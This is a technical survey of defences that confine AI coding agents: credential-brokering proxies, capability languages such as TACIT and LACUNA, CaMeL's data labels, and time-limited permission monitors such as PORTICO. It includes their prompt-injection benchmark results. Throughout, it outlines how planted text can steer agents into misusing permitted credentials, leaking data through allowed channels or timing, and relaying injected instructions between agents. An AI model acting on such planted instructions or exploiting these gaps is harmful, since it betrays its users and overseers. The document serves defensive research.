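Credential brokering lets an agent use a credential without having a copy. The agent gets a placeholder, and a proxy outside the sandbox adds the real secret. Suppose the agent reads the bug report with `gh`, GitHub's command-line tool:

1. The developer stores a GitHub token in the laptop's keychain, outside the sandbox.
2. The harness starts `gh` with a meaningless string where the token would normally be.
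3. `gh` puts this string in its request to GitHub.
4. The proxy checks the request against its rules, replaces the string with the real token, and forwards the request.
5. GitHub returns the bug report, and the proxy passes it to `gh`.

The placeholder is useless to anyone who copies it, because it works only through this proxy. Brokering therefore makes a copyable token more like a protected capability. The developer can also replace the real token without changing anything in the sandbox.

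*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment in which an audit had found credentials scattered through shell settings, project files and configuration files that any user could read. A proxy beside each agent now brokers credentials, so the agents' containers no longer hold any. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) reports a test of a commercial product, Corvic Security Vault, in which the agent's code completed a logged-in request without holding a reusable credential, and unrelated sites received none. The researchers tested their own account with read-only requests, so the result shows that the separation works in one configuration but is weaker evidence that it would stop a determined attacker.

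Instead of using a token, Git can log in over SSH, a protocol for secure remote connections, by signing a message with a private key. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, programs in its sandboxes can request a signature from the host but can't read or copy the key.

Docker also describes two ways for a secret to leak despite the proxy. A service may repeat the secret in its response, for example in an error message that quotes the request. For some secrets, Docker's proxy masks the text and several encoded forms of it, but Docker says this can't guarantee that the secret stays hidden. The secret can also leak through the helper program that fetches it on the host. Docker tells users to keep such programs, and any settings they load, out of folders that the sandbox can write to. Otherwise an agent could alter a program that later runs outside the sandbox with access to the secret.

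### Nono and outbound Workers

Nono and Cloudflare both broker credentials, but they divide access differently.

| | Nono | Cloudflare's outbound Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Where the proxy runs | On the user's computer, outside the sandbox | On the server that runs the sandbox, but outside it |
| What can use a credential | A tool in its own sandbox | Any program in the sandbox that contacts the host |
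| Form of the rules | A profile of allowed commands, methods and paths | JavaScript code that handles each request |

Nono can start each tool in a separate sandbox with its own files, network rules and credentials, which last only for that call. The agent can ask for a tool but can't expand the tool's permissions. An example in Nono's README limits `gh` to the commands `issue list` and `issue view`, and lets it use its GitHub token only for `GET` requests about one repository's issues. The rule on requests matters more because it applies to what the tool sends, regardless of its command line.

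An outbound Worker is a small program that handles web requests leaving a Cloudflare sandbox. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) gives examples of Workers that block every method except `GET`, add a secret to requests for a particular host, and choose a different secret for each sandbox. The customer can also change the rules during a run, for instance by allowing access to GitHub and a package registry during installation and then blocking network access.

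Cloudflare compares this with two other ways to give an agent access. Putting an ordinary token in the sandbox is simple, but the token is easy to leak. An identity token proves which agent is asking, and the agent exchanges it for short-lived access, but many services don't support this. The comparison is fair, although Cloudflare sells an alternative to both.

Within one Cloudflare sandbox, the brokered credential is a form of ambient authority. Any program that contacts `github.com` benefits from the token, including a script that `pip` has just installed. In Cloudflare's GitHub example, the code adds the token to every request for that host, whatever its method or path, so a program in the sandbox can do anything the token allows. A customer could write narrower code or use a separate sandbox for each tool. Nono's example refuses requests by default and lists the exceptions, which makes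 it harder to grant too much by accident.

According to Cloudflare's *Handle outbound traffic*, its Containers product allows internet access by default, and outbound Workers don't intercept encrypted web traffic until the developer turns this on. Until then, a Worker that permits only `GET` requests would not filter most web traffic, because most of it is encrypted. Workers also never handle traffic on ports other than 80 and 443, the usual ports for websites, so the developer has to block that traffic by turning off general internet access.

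### Misuse through the proxy

Brokering prevents theft of the key but not its misuse. Suppose the agent's job includes publishing the finished fix, and the proxy holds the registry token. If planted text leads the agent to put malicious code in the package, the proxy acts as a confused deputy: it adds the token to the upload, and the registry accepts it.

Preventing theft of the key still matters a lot, because a thief could use it from anywhere until somebody noticed and cancelled it. Misuse through the proxy ends when the developer stops the agent or closes the connection. *Caging the Agents* describes a design in which an attacker who takes over the agent gets the proxy's interface but not the raw credentials. The proxy also limits the rate and size of requests. These limits would slow the copying of a large database but do little against a malicious package, which can be small and needs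 only one upload. The damage is also hard to find later, since the log of such an attack, Anthropic warns, shows only a successful, authorized request.

The developer can limit what the agent can do by choosing a token with fewer rights, such as one that can only read a single repository. Cloudflare notes that some services don't offer tokens this narrow, so the proxy has to enforce the limits instead. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* describes a stricter design in which sandboxes usually have no outside connections. Separate tool servers hold the credentials and make changes, so the agent can request only the operations that the team has chosen to offer.

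Even a rule that specifies the exact host, path and account doesn't limit what a permitted message can contain. An agent allowed to comment on bug reports can put the contents of a private file in a comment. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026), which presents a system for confining coding agents, concedes that its rules control where data can go but not what the data encodes. The two attacks that still succeeded in its tests exploited this gap. Scanning outgoing text for known secrets catches only careless or word-for-word leaks.

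*Names Are Not Objects* suggests either tracking data from the files an agent reads to the requests it sends, or never giving one compartment both sensitive data and a way to send it out. For the bug report, the team could have one agent read GitHub without access to private files and another edit the source without network access. Text planted in the report could still reach the second agent through the first one's summary. The second agent couldn't send the private files anywhere itself, but it could copy them into source code that will go to GitHub.

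## Programming languages that confine code

An operating system's sandbox gives every part of a process the same rights. If the tests for the time-out task load a date-parsing library, the library can write to `src/api.py`, because the process can. Any code in a Python program can call `open`, so the library has ambient authority over every file the sandbox lets the process access. Some programming languages avoid this by giving each piece of code its own rights.

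In an object-capability language, a reference to an object is also the right to use it. This works only if code can't forge a reference, for example by turning a number into a memory address. The language also must not offer powerful objects under global names, as Python does with `open`, and code must be able to affect things outside itself only through the objects it has received. A date parser that receives only a string can then return a date but can't open a file, no matter who wrote it. References spread by the same four rules as in a capability operating system, so a developer can see what the parser could affect from what the program passes to it.

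### From E to WebAssembly

Miller and several colleagues developed E, one of the best-known languages of this kind, in the late 1990s. An E library starts with no access to files or the network, so the program that loads it has to pass in whatever it needs. E applies the same rule between machines. An object can send a message to an object on another machine only if it holds a reference to that object. Few programmers switched to a new language to get these protections, and later projects mostly removed the dangerous parts of popular languages. Joe-E, for example, is a subset of Java.

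Hardened JavaScript runs code in compartments, each with its own set of global names. The core of JavaScript can't read a file or contact a server, and a browser or other host adds global objects for those purposes. A compartment can therefore use the network only if its creator puts a suitable object among its globals. Hardened JavaScript also freezes the built-in objects that all compartments share, so that one library can't replace the standard function for sorting lists and receive every list that other libraries sort. Endo, a set of tools based on Hardened JavaScript, can load each package of a program into its own compartment, so a compromised date parser doesn't get the network access that the program's web client needs. The compartments still share a process, so an endless loop in one can stall the others.

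WebAssembly is an instruction format that compilers can produce from C, Rust and other languages. A WebAssembly module has its own memory and can call only the outside functions that its host supplies. The WebAssembly System Interface, or WASI, standardizes a set of these functions. A module opens `src/api.py` by passing WASI a handle for a folder and a path inside it, much as in Capsicum. The host decides at the start which folders the module can use. Developers can often recompile existing C code for WASI with few changes. But WASI gives all the code in a module the same permissions, including any date parser compiled into it. It also has no function for starting another program, which coding agents often do.

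All these systems enforce their limits at run time. They can withhold a file from a function, but they have no general way to tell whether a function received from elsewhere already holds a reference to one.

### A file capability that ends with its block

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a compiler to answer that question about code written by an agent. Its system, TACIT, is a tool server that works with unmodified agents such as Claude Code. Instead of a shell command, the agent sends TACIT a snippet of Scala, a language that Odersky designed. TACIT runs the snippet only if it passes the compiler's checks.

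The check relies on capture checking, an experimental Scala feature that records in a value's type which capabilities the value may hold. If `f` is a file, a function that writes a string to `f` has this type:

`String ->{f} Unit`

The function takes a string, may use `f`, and returns no meaningful result, which Scala calls `Unit`. The part in braces is the capture set. A function of type `String -> Unit` has an empty capture set and is called pure, because it can't use any capability at all. If *C* is a function's capture set and *U* is the set of capabilities it uses when it runs, the compiler guarantees that

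*U* ⊆ *C*

Like Miller's bounds on authority, the capture set may include more than it needs to, but it never omits anything it should list. An analyst using Miller's bounds would have to assume the worst of the agent, but TACIT doesn't, because it receives each snippet in full before any of it runs.

Suppose the agent wants to read the API file:

```
val text = requestFileSystem("/work/src"): fs =>
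  fs.access("api.py").read()
```

`requestFileSystem` creates a capability called `fs` for the folder, passes it to the indented block, and makes it invalid when the block ends. The block returns the file's text, an ordinary string that holds no capability, so the compiler accepts it. The agent might also try to keep its access for later:

```
val later = requestFileSystem("/work/src"): fs =>
  () => fs.access("api.py").read()
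```

This block returns a function that would read the file whenever the agent called it. The compiler rejects the snippet for the following reasons:

1. The function uses `fs`, so its type is `() ->{fs} String`.
2. `requestFileSystem` returns whatever the block returns, so `later` would need a type that mentions `fs`.
3. The name `fs` exists only inside the block, so `later` can't have such a type.

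Storing `fs` in a list or an outside variable fails for the same reason. So does returning the handle for `api.py`, because its type records that it came from `fs`. With the intermediary objects F and R, a program could keep a dead reference, and the error would appear only when the program tried to use it. Here the compiler reports the error before the program runs.

Some of the checks still happen at run time. A path is a string, so the compiler can't tell whether it leads outside `/work/src`, and TACIT's library has to reject any path that does. Similar functions give a block access to listed commands or network hosts.

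### Secrets that code can use but not reveal

The text of `api.py` left the block, although `fs` could not. If the file had contained the cloud key, the next prompt would have sent the key to the company that runs the model. The same can happen under Codex's default sandbox. Reading a file and calling the model are both permitted, and Odersky and colleagues point out that the data moves from one to the other without crossing the sandbox's boundary.

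In TACIT, the developer marks certain folders as classified. Code that reads a file there gets a `Classified` value, a wrapper around the contents. The agent's code can work on the contents through a method called `map`, which accepts only pure functions:

```
val key  = readClassified("secret/credentials")
val size = key.map(s => s.length)
val copy = key.map(s => { out.write(s); s })
```

The compiler accepts the line for `size`, whose result is another `Classified` value. It rejects the line for `copy` because `map` requires a function with an empty capture set. That function writes to the file `out`, so its type is `String ->{out} String`. Opening a new file inside the function wouldn't work either, since `requestFileSystem` needs a capability that a pure function can't hold.

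If the agent prints `size`, the user sees the number on a separate channel, but the agent sees only `Classified(****)`. The wrapper also persists from one snippet to the next, so the agent can keep working with a secret it read earlier.

Pure functions can't do much with a legal contract, so the agent's code can also pass classified text to a second model that the developer trusts, typically one running locally. The answer comes back as a `Classified` value, so the cloud model can write a program that summarizes a contract and saves the summary without seeing either. This is less helpful for a coding agent's main work. The cloud model has to read `src/serialization.py` to fix it, so the developer can't classify that file, though it makes sense to classify keys and customer records stored nearby.

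### What TACIT trusts and what safe mode forbids

TACIT's trusted computing base includes the Scala compiler, the library that provides the capabilities, the software that runs the compiled code, and any local model. Odersky and colleagues trust nothing that the cloud model produces, and they allow for the possibility that it is actively helping an attacker. They don't claim to stop planted text from influencing the agent, but any code the agent writes as a result still has to pass the compiler.

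Ordinary Scala has features that would let a snippet drop a capability from a type. TACIT therefore compiles the agent's code in "safe mode", which has these restrictions:

- Code can't convert a value to another type, or match it against a pattern, without a check.
- It can't use the library module that bypasses capture checking, or the `@unchecked` annotation, which silences compiler warnings.
- It can't use reflection, which finds and calls parts of a program by name while it runs.
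- It can use global objects and functions only if they are safe themselves.
- The compiler must track capabilities, changes to variables, and values that might be missing.

Library authors sometimes need a forbidden feature, for example to store earlier results in a hidden table so that a function runs faster. They can mark such code `@assumeSafe`, and the compiler accepts it without checking that it is safe. Safe mode also allows exceptions, the errors that interrupt a program, because no compiler can rule out events such as running out of memory. An exception could carry information out of a computation, so TACIT catches it and converts it to an ordinary failure value.

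The basic type system behind capture checking has machine-checked proofs, but nobody has yet proved that safe mode as a whole provides the guarantees TACIT depends on.

### How agents performed in TACIT

Odersky and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5 on a made-up Scala project with a folder of API keys and confidential documents. They combined 12 ordinary user tasks with 10 prompt injections, which gave 120 trials per model. In 11 more trials, the user asked for secrets directly or posed as someone with a right to them. Each model ran every trial twice, once with the secrets wrapped in `Classified` and once with them as plain text.

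| Model and mode | Injection trials without a leak | Malicious requests without a leak | User tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, classified | 120 of 120 | 11 of 11 | 99.2% |
| Sonnet 4.6, plain text | 120 of 120 | 9 of 11 | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5, classified | 120 of 120 | 11 of 11 | 90.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5, plain text | 117 of 120 | 3 of 11 | 88.3% |

The perfect scores in classified mode are expected from the design, so they mainly show that the implementation has no obvious holes. Plain text is also a weak baseline. A sandbox that blocked the secret folder would have prevented the leaks too, but the agent then couldn't have done one of its tasks, summarizing a confidential incident report. Sonnet's lower completion rate with plain text may be an artifact, since it often ran out of time or turns and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection.

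The team also ran TACIT on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 27 injection targets, set in simulated banking, travel, Slack and office environments. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini-high, TACIT completed between 40% and 69% of tasks, depending on the environment. Only one attack counted as a success. The user had asked for a particular hotel, and an attacker had planted a recommendation for another one in its reviews. The agent booked the right hotel, but the attack counted because the agent quoted the reviews, including the other hotel's name.

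Writing Scala didn't seem to make agents worse at ordinary work. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues, MiniMax M2.5's score fell slightly, from 43.3% to 41.7%. In the customer service tests, the agents had to rewrite at most 8% of their snippets after compiler errors.

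### Checking an action against the code around it

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) extends the method by putting the model's work inside a running program. A developer writes `agent[T](task)` where the program needs a value of type `T`. When the program reaches this call, the model writes code to produce the value, and the compiler checks that code as if the developer had typed it there. The generated code can use only the names in scope at the call, so the developer controls its permissions by choosing where to put the call.

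LACUNA accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole. Suppose a program has a variable `timeout` set to 10 and asks a model for code that triples it and returns the new number. The model writes one line that sets `timeout` to 30 and another that returns the text "30 seconds". The text is not a number, so the compiler rejects both lines and `timeout` is still 10. In Python, `timeout` would already have changed by the time anyone noticed the error. This guarantee covers only mistakes the compiler can detect. If code passes the check and then uploads one of two files before the network fails, the first file stays uploaded.

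LACUNA also makes classified data more useful. In TACIT, the cloud model has to write the function for `map` without access to the secret. In LACUNA, that function can contain another `agent` call, which goes to a trusted local model. The local model reads the secret and writes code tailored to it, and the compiler requires that code to be pure as well.

The evidence that LACUNA works as well as ordinary tool calling is weaker than the evidence for TACIT. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.0% of 392 customer service tasks with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. Zhao and colleagues call these results "on par", which is generous given the 14-point gap. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 29.1% with LACUNA and 33.2% with ordinary tool calls, and the compiler rejected 89% of its code in the telecom tasks. A model that writes poor Scala completes few tasks under LACUNA, though it also does little damage.

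### CaMeL's labels on data

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, which also has an agent act by writing code. The capabilities in its name (short for "CApabilities for MachinE Learning") are labels on data that record where the data came from and who may read it, and having a labelled value doesn't give a program the right to do anything.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how the system builds on an idea of his own, which uses two models. A privileged model sees the user's request and plans the work, but never reads outside text. A quarantined model reads outside text but can't call tools. If a developer asks an agent to email whoever reported a bug, CaMeL would work roughly like this:

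1. The privileged model reads the request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the bug report, gets an email address from it and sends a message.
2. CaMeL's interpreter runs the program and labels the report as outside data.
3. The quarantined model reads the report and returns an address.
4. The interpreter gives the address the report's label, because the address came from the report.
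5. Before sending, the interpreter applies a policy that checks the recipient's label. If the address isn't trusted, it can ask the developer.

Text planted in the report can't add a step, because the model that wrote the steps never receives the report. The text might still cause the quarantined model to return an attacker's address, which was the flaw in Willison's original idea. The labels are meant to catch this. They give a harness something close to what Hardy's compiler lacked, a record of whose wishes lie behind each value.

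The general technique is information-flow control, which researchers have studied since the 1970s. If a program computes *c* from *a* and *b*, the label of *c* combines theirs:

sources(*c*) = sources(*a*) ∪ sources(*b*)

readers(*c*) = readers(*a*) ∩ readers(*b*)

A policy can then allow the program to send *c* to a person only if that person is in readers(*c*). TACIT checks code before it runs to find which capabilities the code might use. CaMeL checks data during the run, so it can apply rules that depend on facts not known in advance, such as who may read a document the program has just fetched. *CaMeLoT* (2026), an attempt to check CaMeL's policies before the program runs, covered 22 of 28 policies and could not handle most rules about readers.

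Planning before reading suits some tasks much better than others. To fix the time-out option, an agent has to read the code to find out which files to change. A privileged model could write a plan that searches every file and asks the quarantined model for the edits, but a comment planted in the code could then affect those edits. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this a fundamental limitation when the required steps appear only in untrusted data. They partly avoided it for agents that operate a screen by having the planner write many branches in advance, but attackers could then use misleading screen content to steer the agent into a branch they preferred.

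### How well CaMeL holds up

The latest version of the CaMeL paper reports that CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Both Scala papers include CaMeL's scores for individual environments beside their own. This table gives the percentage of tasks completed, and each row also covers about 950 attacks.

| Model | System | Banking | Office | Slack | Travel | Successful attacks |
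|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL | 52.8% | 53.8% | 48.6% | 1.4% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | TACIT | 56.9% | 50.5% | 40.0% | 64.3% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LACUNA | 63.2% | 56.3% | 42.9% | 63.6% | 7 |
| o4-mini-high | CaMeL | 62.5% | 81.4% | 68.6% | 74.3% | 1 |
| o4-mini-high | TACIT | 59.0% | 52.9% | 47.6% | 68.6% | 1 |
| o4-mini-high | LACUNA | 66.0% | 55.5% | 49.5% | 71.4% | 1 |

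Odersky and colleagues describe TACIT's scores as comparable to CaMeL's, but with o4-mini-high TACIT trails CaMeL by 28 points on office tasks and 21 on Slack. CaMeL's 1.4% on travel tasks looks like a failure specific to Gemini, since it scored 74.3% with o4-mini-high. All three systems stopped nearly every attack, so the table is more useful for comparing how well they complete tasks than for judging which is safest.

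Other researchers have found that CaMeL reduces task success more. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that when CaMeL's released code was adapted to the whole benchmark, none of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL solved only 29 of 97 tasks when there was no attack. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its success on the banking tasks. Differences in models, policies and adaptations could explain much of the gap between these results and the 77%, so that figure is not a reliable guide to what a typical user would get.

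Garby and colleagues also identified two gaps in CaMeL's tracking. One arises when a secret determines whether a program changes a public variable. CaMeL labels the variable as secret if it changes but leaves it public otherwise, even though the unchanged value also reveals something about the secret. The other gap is that ordinary Python code around the interpreter retries failed programs without tracking what each failure reveals. Garby and colleagues propose a small language, LLMbda, with a machine-checked proof that secrets can't affect public results except through such things as whether a program finishes. An agent written in LLMbda resisted attacks in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs on the banking tasks.

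CaMeL's protection can also disappear when one agent calls another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents that each used CaMeL. One agent passed on a summary of outside data, and the next treated it as an instruction from its user, so text planted in the data added a step to its plan. The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the separate channels.

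### What the compiler can't check

The compiler cannot check what a library function does outside Scala, so it relies on the function's declared type. For example, TACIT's function for consulting the local model has a pure type, which is accurate only if the model's server keeps no record of its inputs. If the server wrote them to a shared log, confidential contracts would end up there even though the code passed type checking. CaMeL similarly depends on tools labeling their results correctly and on people writing sensible policies. Willison admits that he finds such policies hard himself, and worries that users who face too many approval requests will agree to everything.

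The language can't confine programs that a snippet launches. For the time-out task, the developer would have to let TACIT run `pytest`. The compiler checks that the snippet has permission to start `pytest`, but it doesn't check the code in the tests, which runs with all the rights of TACIT's account. Odersky and colleagues recommend allowing only specific safe commands, such as `git diff`, and adding a sandbox. A coding agent will almost always need the sandbox, because it routinely runs the project's tests.

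Timing channels also remain. A pure function can't send anything, but it can run longer if a password begins with a certain letter, and the agent may be able to measure the delay. TACIT isn't designed to prevent this. Each attempt might reveal only one bit, so limiting how many snippets an agent may run would help somewhat.

None of these systems can determine whether a permitted action is a good idea. Zhao and colleagues warn that an attacker who steers a model into misusing a capability it needs for its task will succeed. An agent can also misuse a capability by mistake. If `src/serialization.py` measures time in milliseconds and the agent writes 30, intending seconds, the snippet compiles and every request times out after 30 milliseconds. A more precise type could separate seconds from milliseconds, but only if someone had defined it. In the airline tests, TACIT gave agents a function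 called `cancelReservation`, which takes a reservation number as a string. The compiler ensures that the agent passes a string, but doesn't check whether the reservation belongs to the right customer.

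## Permissions that last only as long as a task needs them

In TACIT, access to a folder ends when the block of code that requested it finishes. Under most of the other limits described so far, access lasts much longer. If a harness mounts `src/serialization.py` in a sandbox, every command in the run can write to the file, even long after the agent has finished editing it.

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege refers to the privileges that a job needs, but a job has steps, and different steps need different rights. Let *N*(*t*) be the rights an agent needs at step *t*, and *H*(*t*) the rights it holds. Its surplus at that step is

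*H*(*t*) \ *N*(*t*)

A permission list fixed before a task starts has to include every right that any step needs, so even a perfectly chosen list gives the agent more rights than it needs at most steps. Avoiding this requires adding and removing rights while the task runs.

Surplus rights are more dangerous for an agent than for an ordinary program because the agent keeps reading new text as it works. Text planted in a file it opens at step 40 can steer it into using a right it needed only at step 5. Santos-Grueiro calls such a leftover right "lingering authority" and built a monitor, PORTICO, to remove it.

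### Which actions the agent can take now

PORTICO checks each tool call before the harness runs it. It defines an action by its tool, resource and kind of effect, and by the purpose and phase of the task. Reading `src/api.py` and reading `notes/packaging.md` are therefore different actions, although both use the same tool. Santos-Grueiro sorts actions into four nested sets:

- An action is available if the harness offers the tool for it.
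- It is reachable if the tool can also get to the resource from inside the sandbox.
- It is admissible if the policy also allows it, either now or under a rule that could grant it later.
- It is executable if the agent also holds a working right to it at this moment.

executable ⊆ admissible ⊆ reachable ⊆ available

At the start of the time-out task, in a sandbox that hides the cloud key, the sets look like this:

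| Action | Available | Reachable | Admissible | Executable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit `src/api.py` | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Edit `src/serialization.py` | yes | yes | yes | not yet |
| Read `notes/packaging.md` | yes | yes | no | no |
| Read the cloud key | yes | no | no | no |

An ordinary sandbox controls only the second column. The last two columns depend on a task contract, which somebody writes before the run. The contract lists the rights the agent starts with, the rights it may request, the events that end a granted right, and the things it may never do.

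### The time-out task from request to rejection

1. The agent starts with handles for the API file, its test file and a `pytest` run limited to that test. A handle is a reference that works only for one task, one resource and one kind of effect.
2. The agent tries to read `notes/packaging.md`. PORTICO refuses, because the contract forbids it.
3. The agent requests access to `src/serialization.py`. PORTICO finds a matching rule in the contract and issues a grant. This doesn't open the file, but the next prompt offers new handles for it.
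4. The agent reads and edits the file through those handles.
5. PORTICO runs the tests, and they pass. That event closes the grant, and the next prompt no longer offers the handles.
6. The agent tries an old handle again. PORTICO rejects the call before it has any effect.

PORTICO keeps a grant open or reopens it only in response to an event from outside the model, such as the result of a test PORTICO launched, a phase change reported by the harness, or a person's approval. The agent's own statement that it still needs the file doesn't count. Once a grant has closed, the agent needs a new outside event to get the right back.

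The handles work much like the intermediaries that capability systems use for revocation. PORTICO also removes the handles from the model's input, though the file's name and contents remain in the conversation. Santos-Grueiro ran tool calls one at a time. A harness that runs several at once would have to check each handle again just before the call takes effect. Otherwise, an edit that PORTICO had already approved could still go through after the grant closed.

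### What the tests of PORTICO measured

To isolate the effect of revocation, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that never takes rights back. Both versions started with the same rights and issued the same grants at the same steps. Agents completed the task in all 10 runs with each version. Each run also included an attempt to read the temporary resource again after the grant had closed. PORTICO rejected all 10 attempts, while the version without revocation allowed all 10.

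In another six cases, fixed scripts used a handle once and then tried to write with it after closure. PORTICO carried out none of the forbidden writes, while the comparator carried out all six. The results were the same in six cases where a live model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, used a right properly and then received a planted instruction to use it again. The live-model cases covered file writes, changes to Git's data, and connections to dummy servers.

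These small, controlled tests measure compliance with a written task contract. The system PORTICO was compared with could not reject an old handle, so its failures were inevitable. The tests show that PORTICO works as designed, but not how often agents misuse leftover rights in ordinary work.

A larger test used 17 scenarios with tempting but forbidden resources nearby. Agents with full access broke the contract in every run, those in a coarse sandbox in 86% of runs, and those under PORTICO in none. But the same contract determined both what PORTICO blocked and what counted as a violation, so zero violations were expected.

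The effect on task success is easier to interpret. On 37 coding tasks, agents that had only their starting rights succeeded in 21% of runs. Temporary grants raised this to 87%, compared with 97% under a fixed allowlist. In the main test on real Python projects, agents completed all 14 tasks under every method. In supplementary runs on such projects, PORTICO succeeded in 31 of 42 combinations of task and model, and a version that left grants open succeeded in all 42. Some grants had closed too early, and some agents didn't request new ones.

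It's less clear whether hiding unusable actions from the model helps. Santos-Grueiro also tried showing the model a wide menu of actions while keeping PORTICO's checks. No forbidden action got through with either menu. The wide menu led to more blocked attempts in one set of tasks (84 against 67) but fewer in another (39 against 48).

### Who decides what a task needs

PORTICO only enforces the contract, so it can't work out what a task needs. Four other systems assign that decision in different ways: IntentCap (*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026), AgentCap (*AGENTCAP*, Suresh and Gao, 2026), AC4A (*AC4A*, Sharma and Grossman, 2026), and the risk-aware tool filter that Iyer and Babu proposed as a defence for the email agent.

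| System | Who decides | When a right ends |
|---|---|---|
| IntentCap | A model proposes rights within what the user selected, and fixed code accepts or rejects them | After use, or at a set time |
| AgentCap | A policy author, in advance; the model names a purpose from the author's list | After a set time or number of calls |
| AC4A | The user, usually in a dashboard | When the user removes it |
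| Risk-aware filter | Whoever describes the tools and their risks | When the route to the goal no longer needs the tool |

Rights in IntentCap are called leases. A lease has separate fields for things like the tool, the destination and the number of uses, and each field may be filled from only one kind of source. Suppose a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and open an issue in a particular GitHub repository, but hidden text in one PDF names a different repository. After reading that PDF, the model may propose a lease for the wrong repository, but the checker rejects it because the repository's name must come from the user. The PDF can still supply text for the issue.

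Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from four benchmarks, and the checker accepted no unsafe ones. When they merged all the sources into one trusted category, the checker accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have rejected. This is good evidence that keeping the sources apart matters. The weakest assumption is that the labels are right. The team hasn't yet tested the checker against attackers who adapt to the labelling or to the way the model writes leases, and replaying events can't measure how often a complete attack would succeed.

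IntentCap also takes the limits of the user's authority from structured selections, such as chosen files and named destinations. For the time-out task, a developer would have to either select the whole project, which makes the limit much looser, or find the right files before starting the agent.

AgentCap issues a signed token for each approved request. The token specifies which agent may perform which action on which resource, for what purpose, when the permission expires and how many times it can be used. In a sample banking policy, a token to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. Before issuing that token, AgentCap checks, among other things, that the agent already has permission to read the balance and that the recipient's name doesn't come only from untrusted text.

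AgentCap reduced the success rate of attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark from 45.63% to 5.09% with GPT-4o and from 33.23% to zero with GPT-5.4. When there was no attack, it reduced the task completion rate by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

The model itself declares the purpose, so a hijacked model can declare any purpose on the list. The check on where arguments come from is probably more useful, but it depends on the policy's author marking every sensitive argument and every untrusted field. Some of the attacks that still worked against GPT-4o used arguments or fields the author had not marked. Other attacks only changed what the agent said, which no check on tool calls can prevent.

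AgentCap also gives each agent a trust score *s*, which starts at 0.8 by default. A denied request or other suspicious event reduces it to 0.7*s*, and a normal event raises it to *s* + 0.01(1 − *s*). One denial lowers the starting score to 0.56, and the agent then needs about 80 normal events to get back to 0.8. The sample banking policy requires a score of 0.8 to send money, so under these settings an attacker who provokes a single denied request could stop an agent from making payments until its score recovers.

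AC4A has users grant rights over resources instead of tools. A permission such as "read, June 2026" covers a calendar whether the agent uses the calendar's programming interface or its web page. Each application supplies a function that works out what a request needs, and another that subtracts what the user has granted. AC4A allows the request only if nothing remains:

*Need* \ *Have* = ∅

In a flight-booking demonstration, an agent with that permission could look for free days in June. AC4A blocked it from reading the July calendar and from adding an event on 29 June. When the agent used the web page, AC4A covered the forbidden parts before it saw them. Sharma and Grossman report case studies but no attack rates, so the main result is that one set of permissions can govern both routes.

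AC4A's weakest assumption is that applications describe their resources correctly. If a calendar's function lists only January for a request that also reads February, AC4A lets the agent see both months. Parts of a web page that nobody has described stay visible by default, which goes against the principle of fail-safe defaults. AC4A also does little to limit how long a permission lasts. A user might grant write access to a date so that the agent can change one event, and the agent could later use the same permission to delete another.

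The risk-aware filter searches for a sequence of tools that leads to the goal. A risky tool on that route stays hidden until the facts that authorize it are in the current state *s*:

visible tools = {*tool* on the next part of the route : *tool* is low-risk, or its required facts ⊆ *s*}

For example, the email-sending tool might require the fact `recipient_confirmed`. In 240 trials per model, planted instructions led to a risky call 25% of the time with a filter that did not account for risk, and never with the risk-aware one. When the attacker could forge the required fact, the rate returned to 25%. Iyer and Babu wrote the benchmark, and 25% is the share of tasks in which they included a risky shortcut. All seven models gave identical rates, which suggests that the figures reflect the design of the tasks more than the models.

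The filter's weakest assumption is that only trusted steps can establish those facts. The filter also doesn't check the arguments passed to a visible tool. Once `recipient_confirmed` is true, the agent can still put a different address in the call, a problem IntentCap and AgentCap are designed to prevent. Facts are also never removed from the state, so a confirmation for one email would still count if the task later required a second email.

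### A design for organizations

A company might run thousands of agents a day, far too many to approve their permissions one run at a time. Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, proposes a design for this case, published by Cloudflare. An administrator writes a template for each kind of task. When a run begins, its rights can't exceed the overlap of

template ∩ rights of the person or system starting the task ∩ rights of the agent service

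Data owners can set rules that narrow the agent's permissions further. The credential expires no later than the end of the task, and it works only with a key that the harness holds, so someone who steals only the credential can't use it.

During the run, the agent's rights can only shrink. Silverlock calls the mechanism the Trust Ratchet, and illustrates it with an agent that checks a company's accounts every night:

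1. For ten minutes, the agent may fetch a report from a payment processor, read two ledgers, open a support case with the processor, and post a summary to the finance team's chat channel.
2. The agent fetches the report, which the policy classifies as protected. The harness holds the report back while it and the network controls remove access to the processor and its support desk. The model receives the report only after every control has confirmed the change.
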